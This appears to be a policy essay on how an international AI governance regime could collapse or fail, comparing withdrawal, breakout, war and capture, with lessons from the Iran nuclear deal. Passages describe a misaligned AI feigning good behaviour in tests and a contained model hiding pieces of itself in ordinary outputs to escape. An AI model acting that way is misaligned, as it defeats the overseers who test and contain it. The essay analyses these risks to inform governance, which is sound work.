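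The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment with no notice period. Donald Trump took the United States out in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. From July 2019 it broke them one at a time, saying it would reverse each step if it got the promised economic benefits. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April.

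| | Under the deal | Just before the June 2025 strikes | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% | Unknown |
| Stock | About 200 kg, at up to 3.67% | About 440 kg at up to 60%, and several tonnes less enriched | Unknown |
| Time to make enough material for one bomb | At least a year | Probably a week or two | Unknown |
| Inspections | Close monitoring, including at enrichment plants | Reduced, but inspectors still visited the plants | No access to the bombed sites |

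Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes at low levels of enrichment. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has already had roughly 60% of the processing it needs to reach 90%, and uranium at 60% has had more than 95%. A ceiling on AI could likewise leave developers close to what it prohibits if most of the difficult work lies below the ceiling.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The strikes seem to have destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). But the IAEA and Western governments believe that most of Iran's 60% enriched uranium survived, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. Shortly before the attack, Iran announced a fourth enrichment plant, which inspectors have never seen.

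Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. By February 2026, the IAEA could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Iran told the agency that the attacks had made normal inspections legally untenable. The agency had to rely on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles at the tunnel entrance but not what they were carrying.

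Britain, France and Germany used the deal's own procedure to restore UN sanctions in September 2025. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva in February 2026 without reaching an agreement, and on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June, but fighting resumed on 8 July. Nakhoul and Irish (2026) reported in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* that by mid-November the war had reached a stalemate in which each government seemed to think time was on its side. According to Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan was.

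The US-Iran talks have stalled over a commitment problem on both sides. Washington wants Iran to promise in writing to eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asks what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed (Hindustan Times, *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*). He will discuss Iran's uranium enriched to 60% but won't send it abroad. Giving it up would be the kind of transfer that Fearon thinks can prevent a war, but Iran would lose its bargaining power against a country that has already left one deal and attacked Iran twice.

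The war has also politically damaged the government that chose it. Vice-President JD Vance blamed it for the Republicans' loss of the Senate in November, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026). Trump agreed but said he would do it again, and he and Israel were reportedly considering another offensive. Leaders of democracies will evidently sometimes use force even when it does them great political damage, which is slight evidence against the view that nobody would ever enforce an AI treaty.

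For an AI regime, the most useful evidence in this case is about inspections. Bombing set back the plants, but it also left outsiders knowing much less about the material. An attack on a data centre could do the same, since its owner might expel the inspectors and keep copies of the models. The case also shows how one exit can lead to another. The United States openly withdrew, Iran then openly exceeded the limits, and the strikes came seven years after the withdrawal. Nobody can be sure that the withdrawal caused the war, because Israel had considered bombing Iran before the deal existed, but Iran had no 60% uranium while the deal was working.

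The comparison is weaker in other respects. The deal limited Iran's technology and gave it economic benefits in return, whereas a US–China regime would limit both countries' technology. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its attackers could expect to survive whatever it did. China and the United States both have them, which makes an attack on either less likely but much worse if it happens. Iran also took years to raise its enrichment from 3.67% to 60%, and inspectors could measure the level to a fraction of a percent. An AI developer might make a comparable advance in months, and nobody knows what level of AI capability corresponds to 90% enrichment, which is weapons-grade.

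### What war would do to AI

A war over Taiwan would immediately interrupt the supply of new chips. American firms such as Nvidia depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, as Brundage describes. Even if the factories survived, they would still need materials, engineers and spare parts from abroad. Losing the factories might hurt China less than the United States, because American export controls have already forced China to develop its own production.

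Existing chips would keep working, and governments could take control of them. If half of the world's AI chips were serving customers when war broke out, moving them to research would double research compute. At the 2.25-fold annual growth described earlier, that would make up for about ten months without new chips. Algorithms would also keep improving, though more slowly if researchers had less hardware for experiments. A short war might therefore speed up the most dangerous work while cutting the total supply of chips. A long war that destroyed power stations, data centres and chip factories would be more likely to slow everything down.

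The Second World War shows how much emergency spending can do. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and the United States exploded a bomb in July 1945 after a crash programme that took about three years and $2 billion. In peacetime, probably no government would have spent so much on such an uncertain idea. AI already attracts enormous private investment, so wartime spending would probably make less difference. But a government at war could also override local opposition to power plants and order companies to pool their researchers.

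War would also make research more secret. American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940. A Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the papers had disappeared, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 urging him to start a Soviet programme. The secrecy had alarmed a rival it was meant to keep uninformed. In an AI race, secrecy would also stop outside researchers from finding mistakes in a laboratory's safety work.

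Armies would deploy new systems with less testing, because waiting could mean losing a battle. Brundage expects this kind of competition to make caution seem an unacceptable disadvantage even in peacetime. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement would probably not last long if the side that ignored it was winning.

### Whether a war could lower the risk of extinction

Someone who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone might conclude that a war that set back AI development would be better than no war, because even a terrible war might save more people than it killed if it delayed superintelligence and people used the time to make it safe. Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, believe that the current path has an unacceptably high likelihood of ending in human extinction, but their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, does not conclude that war would be better.

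The argument isn't absurd, and simple arithmetic shows when it holds. Suppose a conventional war kills 10 million people, a nuclear war kills another 2 billion, and the world's population is 8 billion. The war saves lives on average only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than the amount in the last column.

| Chance of nuclear escalation | Expected deaths from the war | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
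|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10% | 210 million | 2.6 percentage points |
| 30% | 610 million | 7.6 percentage points |

If extinction is currently 50% likely, requiring a war to reduce that risk by a few percentage points may seem a modest requirement. Someone who also counts future generations would accept even more deaths for a smaller reduction. For a person with these beliefs, the deaths alone don't refute the claim, and it matters more whether the war would reduce the risk at all.

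There is good reason to doubt that an attack would reduce the risk of disaster. The modelled attacks described earlier delayed a determined state by roughly one to five years, and the survivors would resume their work with more hatred and less trust. In the racing model, increasing the enmity between two teams from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 19% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability. The delay would have to reduce the risk by 14 percentage points just to offset that increase.

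A war so destructive that nobody could build advanced chips for decades would gain more time. But it would kill a large part of humanity, probably including many of the people who might have used the time to study AI safety. Knowledge of how to build AI would survive in books and on hard drives. The governments that rebuilt AI might be military dictatorships, and Barnett and Scher treat permanent authoritarian rule as a catastrophe in its own right.

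A war might instead frighten the survivors into cooperating. This happened to some extent after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, but they had only come close to war. After the Second World War, the former allies entered a nuclear arms race even though the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone the danger. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb three years later.

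Nobody starting a war could ensure that it wrecked the data centres, stayed non-nuclear and left the survivors more cautious. An agreed halt would also gain time, and Barnett and Scher rate it as the only one of their four scenarios with a low risk of both war and loss of control. Even if their pessimistic view of AI is right, the case for a war depends on such a halt being impossible, and a war would make it harder to agree on one afterwards.

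## A regime that survives but fails

A regime can fail while its council still meets and its inspectors still file reports. Unlike a war or an open withdrawal, such a failure may not be obvious to everyone. Members might loosen the limits so far that nobody is restrained, or lose control of the AI that the limits allow. The regime could also fail with its limits fully in force, if whoever runs it uses its powers to rule or if a temporary halt never ends.

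Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the agreement would have only a 14% chance of staying intact for 30 years.

### Limits that wear away

Some of the best evidence on erosion comes from Anthropic, an American AI developer. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic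 narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with risk reports, external review and recommendations for the whole industry. The company revised it four more times between April and July. Frequent revisions don't necessarily weaken a policy, since rules for a fast-moving technology have to change, but Anthropic didn't need the consent of any rival or government for any of these changes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many people who follow the industry closely think the company broke its commitments, and that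 some now consider all such promises worthless.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a one-page document. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an outside evaluator and to put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems.

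Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient evaluator, and nobody could take it to court for ignoring a strict one. The accord isn't a cooperative regime, because it puts no obligations on any state, but a badly eroded treaty might look much like it, with many auditors and meetings but no binding limits.

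These cases are only a partial guide to treaties. Anthropic worried about rivals who had promised nothing, but a US–China treaty would bind the main rivals too. Anthropic's explanation would apply to a treaty only if an outsider caught up or a member cheated. A treaty member also can't rewrite the text by itself. A government can force a company to stop, but nobody has that kind of power over Washington or Beijing. In June 2026, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, which the company could do only by disabling them for everyone.

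The pressures are similar, though. A government that polices its own companies will hear that every delay helps the other side, and it may also depend on those companies for growth and weapons. GovAI notes that AI laws in California, New York and the European Union build on company frameworks. If a treaty used such frameworks to define adequate safety, the companies could loosen the treaty by revising their frameworks.

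China would have its own version of the problem. One analyst tested *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, by asking how Chinese officials and companies would respond. The plan starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and relies on independent national regulators that can shut down training runs and dissolve companies. The analyst doubts that regulators in a one-party state could stay independent. They might start by under-reporting one training run and accepting one rigged test, and end up protecting a laboratory they were supposed to restrain.

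Local officials would have reasons to help laboratories evade the treaty, because their careers benefit from investment and growth. During China's air-pollution campaign of 2013–17, authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. A laboratory could also train several models below the treaty's threshold, file correct paperwork for each, and then merge the models into a stronger one.

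The pollution case also offers some hope, because the cheating declined once Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The analyst suggests central inspections for AI, possibly with help from the Party committees already inside technology companies, and points to China's civil nuclear industry, which admits international inspectors. Central inspections seem a realistic way to control a disobedient province, but they wouldn't help if Beijing itself wanted the laboratory to continue. The analyst also cautions against treating China as the only obstacle, since the United States and its laboratories may currently be the larger one.

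The first signs of failure would be small administrative changes. Exemptions would become routine, inspectors would wait longer for access, and members would redefine a threshold shortly before an important company reached it. A limit on chips can also weaken without being changed, because better algorithms make the same chips more dangerous. Members could still leave an eroded regime easily, but those that benefit from the loose limits would have little reason to. An honest member that kept holding back because it believed reports that others were complying would be the most exposed.

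### Capture by whoever runs it

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) call arrangements like the single international project an International Monopoly. They trace the idea to the early nuclear age, when many scholars and policymakers preferred it. A monopoly could reduce national sovereignty, but it would need less invasive monitoring than a system of caps, presumably because inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody else had a frontier project, rather than examine dozens of permitted ones.

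That harm would be greater with AI than with nuclear weapons. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo points out that a president can't use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of his own country, because threatening to bomb voters would do little to help him in domestic politics. A superintelligence would be very good at domestic politics, and it could also do the work of soldiers and officials, who have sometimes stopped a would-be ruler by refusing orders.

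A monopoly is dangerous mainly because it puts several kinds of power in the same hands:

| What the central body controls | How someone could use it to rule | Proposed check | Where the check is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest models | Out-plan every opponent, including courts and rival parties | Let several companies in several countries reach the same level | Their governments might take them over together |
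| The chips | Cut off any state or company that resists | Divide control, so that each power can stop the other's chips | The two powers might agree to share the rule |
| The monitoring | Read what people ask their AI systems | Keep no records of users' requests | Whoever operates the system could quietly start keeping them |
| The training | Give the models a secret loyalty | Publish the research and the values that go into each model | Outsiders must be able to confirm that the published model is the one in use |

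Plan A uses all of these checks to some degree. By the mid-2030s, several companies in different countries have equally good AI, so a customer who distrusts one company can go to another. Kokotajlo compares the published information about their models to the ingredient label on food.

The privacy protection is much weaker. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that inspectors would have physical access to nearly all the computing society runs on. The plan's caps would allow 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to run with a firm guarantee that the operator keeps no user data, another 100 million with a probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If all of these were in use, about 99.9% of the computing would have no guarantee of either kind. Kokotajlo replies that the plan would still work with far more private computing and without its ban on releasing advanced models. He also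 thinks most alternatives would make surveillance worse.

A harder problem, raised by a commenter on the essay, is that every plan for surviving AI and spreading power widely has a nearly identical version that gives the power to the people carrying it out. Those people would have good reasons to choose the second version, and China might well prefer Plan A without its privacy rules. Kokotajlo answers that governments could turn authoritarian under any plan. He is right, and public research would at least force conspirators to deceive or win over many more people. But a joint regime would also give conspirators monitoring equipment that they would otherwise have to build.

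Divided control also protects governments more than their citizens. It makes it hard for either the United States or China to rule the other, but Friedman notes that AI could still concentrate power in the Party-state within China. The same could happen in the United States if a president gained control of the AI laboratories. Two governments that watched each other carefully might still not object to how each treated its own people.

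Someone who captured the MIRI treaty's institutions would gain less, because nobody would be training stronger models. They would still get inspectors and chips, though, and could use the chips to break the ban. Even Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, rate its risk of harmful lock-in as medium, the same as today's lightly regulated competition. They rate the risk from a single American national project as high. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Someone could also seize power without a regime in place. Members of the AI Futures Project have put the chance of a company head using AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, provided AIs don't take over first.

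Early signs of capture would include a widening gap between the models available to insiders and those available to everyone else, secret instructions to the models, emergency powers that officials keep renewing, and auditors who lose access after an unwelcome report. Members would have to act quickly, because a state that had closed its laboratories to join a monopoly would need years to rebuild them, and the captured body could shut off the state's chips as soon as it gave notice that it was leaving. If every other country belonged, the state's citizens could not escape the regime by moving abroad.

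### Loss of control inside the permitted project

Members can follow every rule and still build something they can't control. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that AI can cause disasters during development, and compare this with the Manhattan Project. A monopoly on development therefore doesn't remove that danger, though it may give the developers more time to deal with it.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a few months would almost certainly be too short for the research, and that even a decade might not be enough if only humans did it. He expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and perhaps to restart some training from the beginning. His main worry is that a clever system with the wrong goals might behave well during every test because it understood that people would change it if it misbehaved. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even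 if the world adopts Plan A.

Plan A tries to contain AI systems until researchers can trust them. According to *Introducing Plan A*, AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the systems did, and red teams would keep attacking the defences. Guards would search people for storage devices. The network connection would be so slow that copying out a model would take decades. At about 16 kilobytes a second, for example, a 10-terabyte model would take 20 years. But a data centre serving millions of customers would need a far faster connection, so the limit would have to exempt ordinary answers, and a model could try to hide pieces of itself in them. Alexander acknowledges that none of these measures would hold a superintelligence.

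People sometimes object that a single project puts everyone at the mercy of one mistake. That is true, but a superintelligence that escaped from one of five competing projects could also kill everyone. Suppose each of $n$ hurried projects has an independent chance $h$ of causing such a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

If five projects each have a 10% risk of failure, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 41%. A single careful project with a 15% risk would be much safer, and the five would match it only if each had a risk of about 3%. But projects that use the same methods tend to share faults. In the extreme case, where either all five fail or none does, the total risk is only 10%, and the single careful project is more dangerous.

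Having several projects is an advantage when failures are small enough to survive. One developer's accident can warn the others, and their AI systems can help contain the damage. A monopoly has no independently built system to compare with its own, and its staff might all share the same mistaken theory of safety. Plan A is meant to keep this benefit by having several developers check one another while they develop AI at an agreed, slower pace. Centralisation without the slower pace would be much less useful. Barnett and Scher rate the loss-of-control risk of an American national project as high, even though the project could impose safeguards centrally, because it would still be racing other countries.

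An observer might see nothing wrong until it was too late. Possible signs include monitoring systems from different developers disagreeing about the same model, model reasoning that people can no longer read, and managers explaining away alarms to keep to a schedule. A project that reached superhuman AI without halting should also cause concern, because Kokotajlo expects many halts. Members could legally leave, but leaving wouldn't protect them from an escaped system. They would be safer with the right to stop the project, especially if one worried member could do it without persuading the rest.

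### A halt that never ends

Few credible voices want to freeze all AI permanently, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, which is sceptical of pauses. But a halt with no end date, such as the MIRI treaty's, could become permanent if nobody ever agreed that the conditions for relaxing it had been met. Even Plan A would allow its pause to continue indefinitely if the alignment problem remained unsolved.

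A halt could do enormous harm. Alexander warns in *Introducing Plan A* that blocking technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, leading to avoidable poverty and death and sometimes to a pessimism that is hard to escape. A halt would also leave people to face nuclear war, engineered pandemics, mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules) and other dangers without help from better AI. As research makes AI safer, the remaining risk from AI falls while the accumulated risk from everything else rises, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. He expects that point to come after decades rather than centuries.

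A rough calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and that each decade of research halves the risk. Another year of delay then removes the following amounts:

| Years of delay so far | Remaining extinction risk from AI | Reduction from one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.3 percentage points |
| 20 | 12.5% | 0.8 percentage points |
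| 50 | 1.6% | 0.1 percentage points |

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If safe superintelligence could have prevented all of those deaths, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a year of delay is about as bad as a 0.85 percentage point increase in extinction risk. Under these assumptions, the halt should end after about 20 years. Someone who cares almost entirely about humanity's long-term survival would count only the 0.1% and would wait about 50 years.

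The reply that delay does little harm compared with extinction is therefore right in the early years of this example. The first year of delay prevents roughly four times as much harm as it causes, even on the most generous view of what AI could do for medicine. Kokotajlo makes the same point to Semafor, saying that people can enjoy the growth from AI only if they avoid its risks. He also thinks that AI frozen at its present level would still change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. The argument becomes much weaker if research stops making AI safer, which could easily happen under a strict cap because researchers could study only weak systems. The deaths caused by delay would then continue without any further reduction in risk.

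Signs that a halt was becoming permanent would include review conferences that never apply the agreed tests, new tests that appear as soon as somebody passes the old ones, and enforcement funding that grows while safety research shrinks. Companies selling the permitted models might also lobby to keep newer competitors out. Members could leave by the ordinary procedure, and the most impatient probably would. Alexander considers a collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly, so a halt that most members resent is more likely to break than to last. It could become permanent only if leaving were nearly impossible. The halt would also need inspectors in more places as dangerous training came to require fewer chips, and this wider inspection would give a captured regime more power.

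### How hard it should be to leave

Measures that stop a member from leaving to race, such as kill switches, foreign data centres and long notice periods, would also stop it from escaping a tyrannical or pointless regime. They work the same way whatever its reasons for leaving.

Suppose a strong lock on withdrawal reduces the chance of collapse from 48% to 20%, and a renewed race ends in extinction 30% of the time. The lock then prevents extinction in 8.4 cases out of 100. Suppose also that the regime has a 10% chance of capture, and that members of a captured regime could escape 60% of the time without the lock but only 10% with it. The lock then makes tyranny permanent in 5 more cases out of 100. The lock is worth having unless permanent tyranny is more than about 1.7 times as bad as extinction. If the chance of capture is above 17%, though, the lock does more harm than good even if the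 two outcomes are equally bad.

How hard a regime should be to leave therefore depends on what it controls. Strong barriers to exit are less risky in the MIRI treaty than in a single international project, because the treaty's institutions would have no superhuman AI for anyone to seize. A joint project would make capture more likely and harder to undo, so its members would need a dependable way to break it up.

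Friedman would start with narrow obligations, reversible concessions and withdrawal periods, and would have outsiders settle disputes. He argues that deliberately exposing data centres to a rival creates valuable hostages and tempts each side to strike first. His approach gives a would-be ruler less to capture, but it also lets a member that wants to race leave easily.

Members could reduce the conflict by keeping the cap on AI in force until they agreed to raise it, while letting the central body's powers over models and monitoring data expire every few years unless each member renewed them. A state that feared capture could then dismantle the body and still be bound by the cap. This would work only if members kept enough inspectors and chips of their own to enforce the cap afterwards. But those chips would shorten the breakout time of any member that decided to cheat.

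## Which exits are better than having had no regime

A government deciding whether to make a regime has to weigh three risks. Let $d$ be the risk of catastrophe with no regime, $g$ the risk if the regime succeeds and $c$ the risk if it collapses. A catastrophe here is human extinction or any other disaster from which people can't recover, including permanent dictatorship. If the regime succeeds with probability $s$, it lowers the total risk when

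$$sg + (1-s)c < d$$

Suppose $g$ is below $d$, so that success would be safer than having no regime. If $c$ is also below $d$, even a collapse beats the no-regime baseline, and the regime is worth trying however likely it is to fail. If $c$ is above $d$, a collapse is worse than never having tried, and the regime is worth trying only when

$$s > \frac{c-d}{c-g}$$

Someone fairly relaxed about AI might put $d$ at 10% and $g$ at 2%, but $c$ at 40%, because an overhang would make a later race much more dangerous. The regime then needs a 79% (30/38) chance of success. Someone who expects an unrestrained race to end badly might put $d$ at 80%, $g$ at 10% and $c$ at 90%, in which case the regime needs only a 12.5% (10/80) chance.

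The optimist has little to gain from the regime, since success removes 8 percentage points of risk and a collapse adds 30. For the pessimist, success removes 70 points and a collapse adds 10, so collapse could be up to seven times as likely as success without the regime raising the expected risk. This is why pessimists about the default path will accept a fragile regime that optimists would reject.

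Plan A estimates a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment. If all of those cases count as collapses, the optimist should support the deal only if $c$ is below about 19%. The pessimist should support it even if a collapse made catastrophe certain.

The test so far leaves out the harm of delaying useful AI. If the delay is as bad as adding 5 percentage points of risk, the regime needs a 92% chance of success to be worthwhile for the optimist and a 19% chance for the pessimist. If the delay is as bad as adding more than 8 points, the optimist should reject even a regime that is sure to succeed.

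The risk $c$ is also an average over very different endings. Suppose the optimist thinks that a quiet collapse leaves an 8% risk and a violent one 60%. If four-fifths of collapses are quiet, the average is 18.4%, just low enough to support the deal. If only three-quarters are quiet, it is 21%, which is too high. For an optimist, preventing the few worst endings may matter more than making the regime last longer.

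### Whose estimates to believe

Thomas Larsen, Plan A's lead author, thinks the world is on track for a "really scary status quo", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland has tried to put numbers on the alternatives. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, an article for the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, reports Lifland's median estimates for plans that begin in early 2029:

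| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the longer lead for safety | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 45% | 25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% |
| D | Races | 25% | 10% |

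Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and is confident only that Plan A is substantially better than B, C and D. His co-authors disagree about racing, with estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D ranging from Kokotajlo's 10% to Ryan Greenblatt's 55%.

The table doesn't give the risk after a collapse, but we can calculate an upper limit from it. Lifland's takeover risk under Plan A is 28%, which already includes the chance that the deal fails. If half of all deals fail, the average risk after a failure can't exceed 56%, even if the successful deals carry no risk. That is well below the 75% for Plan D, so on these figures a typical collapse would be better than racing. But having no regime wouldn't always mean racing. If Plans B, C+, C and D were equally likely, the baseline risk would be 60%, and a collapse might be hardly any better. Plan D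 is estimated to be the most likely path, at 25–50%, so the true comparison probably lies between these two. These figures are rough medians and cover only AI takeover, so they are of little use for judging the risk of war or dictatorship.

A co-author of Plan A is more worried about failure. The essay *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* puts the chance of a great future at 95% after ten well-managed years of Plan A, 50% after ten years of a crude cap on compute that can't tell safety research from other work, and 20% with no slowdown. It also gives about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or degrades within ten years, and about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes it. In the worst case, where these failures never coincide, the deal avoids both 30% of the time. Plan A would then bring a great future in at least 28.5% of cases, even if every failure ended in disaster,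 which is still better than the 20% with no slowdown. With the same failure rates, the crude cap would guarantee only 15%, so it beats no slowdown only if some failures still lead to a great future. The essay says that a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing, but not reliably so.

Davidson, of Forethought, is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but he thinks the overhang matters most if the default path is fairly safe, with, say, a 10% risk of extinction. A collapse could then create the danger the deal was meant to avoid. His objection depends on governments being unwilling to destroy their data centres when the deal fails. If they are willing, $c$ is much lower and the objection is much weaker.

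MIRI's researchers start from a much higher $d$ because they expect loss of control by default. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that Plan A would work as written because people and AIs studying alignment together would probably settle on wrong answers. But Soares thinks the attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to a full shutdown. For him, the best ending for Plan A would be its replacement by something stricter.

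Sceptics of superintelligence reject the baseline. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible and sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and people who don't. Joshua Saxe points to radiologists, whom forecasters wrongly expected AI to replace. Zvi thinks both are mistaken about superintelligence, but agrees that anyone who shares their premise should oppose Plan A. If $d$ is close to zero, a regime can't lower it by much, and even a modest risk from collapse makes the regime worse than having none.

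Some versions of this view hold that success would be worse than collapse. One participant in an online debate about a global pause puts the risk of extinction from alignment failure at 1–2%, but the risk of tyranny if a pause worked at 30–40%. On these estimates, $g$ is at least 30%, and the best outcome would be for the regime to fail quickly. An opponent replied that a world body with military powers is very different from an ordinary treaty with inspections by several parties. The first participant thought that enforcing a pause would very likely require something like the world body. They disagree about capture, and the MIRI treaty and Plan A are both attempts to show that the first participant is wrong.

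### What a failed regime leaves behind

The risk after a collapse depends on what changed while the regime lasted. Safety research is the most obvious gain, because published methods would remain available. According to Hamamoto, Plan A would give safety research 100 billion H100-years of compute and the equivalent of one million researcher-years, compared with 500,000 H100-years and 200 researcher-years in a race.

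Most of that compute would arrive late. If safety research received a constant share of Plan A's growing stock, the first three years would supply less than half a percent of the ten-year total. Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster by then. A collapse in 2033 would therefore come with a large overhang and most of the safety work still to be done. But half a percent of 100 billion is hundreds of times what safety research would get in the race, so an early collapse wouldn't necessarily leave researchers worse prepared.

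The research also has to apply to the systems built after the collapse. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* imagines a long pause before anyone invented the transformer, during which safety researchers would have produced work that was mostly useless for today's models. The same could happen if researchers spent ten years learning to monitor AI that reasons in readable language and developers racing after the collapse then switched to neuralese, which people can't read. A halt at a low level of capability is more exposed to this problem than Plan A, but it leaves a smaller overhang.

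The essay suggests that members could preserve more of the gain by storing models built by slower but safer methods alongside their reserve chips, along with many special chips that can run only those models. If the deal failed, those models would give members a large supply of comparatively trustworthy AI researchers, and the special chips would be no use for training anything more dangerous.

Among the regime's other gains, better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would still work, as would laws passed to cope with unemployment. Inspection equipment would survive in storage but would be useless without access to the other side's buildings. Officials and scientists who had worked together for years would at least know whom to contact.

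However, a collapse would leave more competitors, and probably more distrust than if the members had never made promises to each other. It might also use up the political support for trying again. A president who gave up years of growth for a failed deal would have trouble winning support for another, and so would that president's successors. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* lists this lost support, lost lead time and the extra compute among the ways an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off than before.

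Arms control offers some evidence about what survives:

- **Technical understanding.** In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Their work outlasted the testing moratorium that collapsed in 1961. The treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because states couldn't reliably tell them from earthquakes without inspections.
- **Limits.** The United States never ratified the SALT II treaty of 1979, yet both superpowers broadly kept to its limits until 1986. The START treaty expired in December 2009, and its replacement, New START, took effect 14 months later. On-site inspections stopped in between, but neither side used the gap to build up its forces.
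- **Monitoring.** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force. Its network of about 300 stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests anyway.
- **Norms.** The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 renounced war and failed completely to prevent the Second World War. Prosecutors at Nuremberg then relied on it to show that waging aggressive war had already been illegal.

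Failed agreements can evidently help later ones. But people remember treaties that had successors better than those that had none, and the Iran deal and New START show that inspections and limits can both disappear. More importantly, the states that reached later agreements had time to try again. Nuclear weapons were about as dangerous in 1961 as in 1958, and neither superpower could win permanently in the gap between agreements. If a collapsed AI regime led to an intelligence explosion within weeks, the experts would still know each other, but they might have no time to negotiate.

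In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander notes that the START treaties survived for a few decades and the Iran deal for barely two years, so he wants members to get what they need from an AI deal within a decade or two. A regime designed with that time limit in mind would publish its research as it went along instead of waiting for a final report.

### Comparing the exits

The table compares the exits by how much warning the other members get and what kind of world each exit leaves. The entries describe typical cases, and some would change a good deal depending on the regime's design.

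| Exit | Warning time | Remaining cooperation | Overhang | Violence | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned relaxation | Years | High | Small, if members raise the limits in steps | None | Good until dangerous models exist |
| Lawful withdrawal | Usually months | Some, especially among those who stay | Small if early, large if chips have piled up | None at first | Fair, though the leaver keeps its new models |
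| Secret breakout | Years to none | Little after discovery | The cheater uses it first | None until discovery | Fair if found early, very poor if it succeeds |
| Open racing | Days to months | Little | Large if chips or algorithms have piled up | Little at first | Worse with each advance |
| Destruction of compute | Hours to days | Very little | Mostly gone, except for algorithms | Low if staff destroy the chips, higher with missiles | Slow for the economy, slower for trust |
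| War | Days to months | Almost none | Depends on which chips survive | Extreme | The deaths are permanent |
| Survival in name only | Often none | High on paper | Members use it up gradually | None at first | Good if noticed early, poor after capture |

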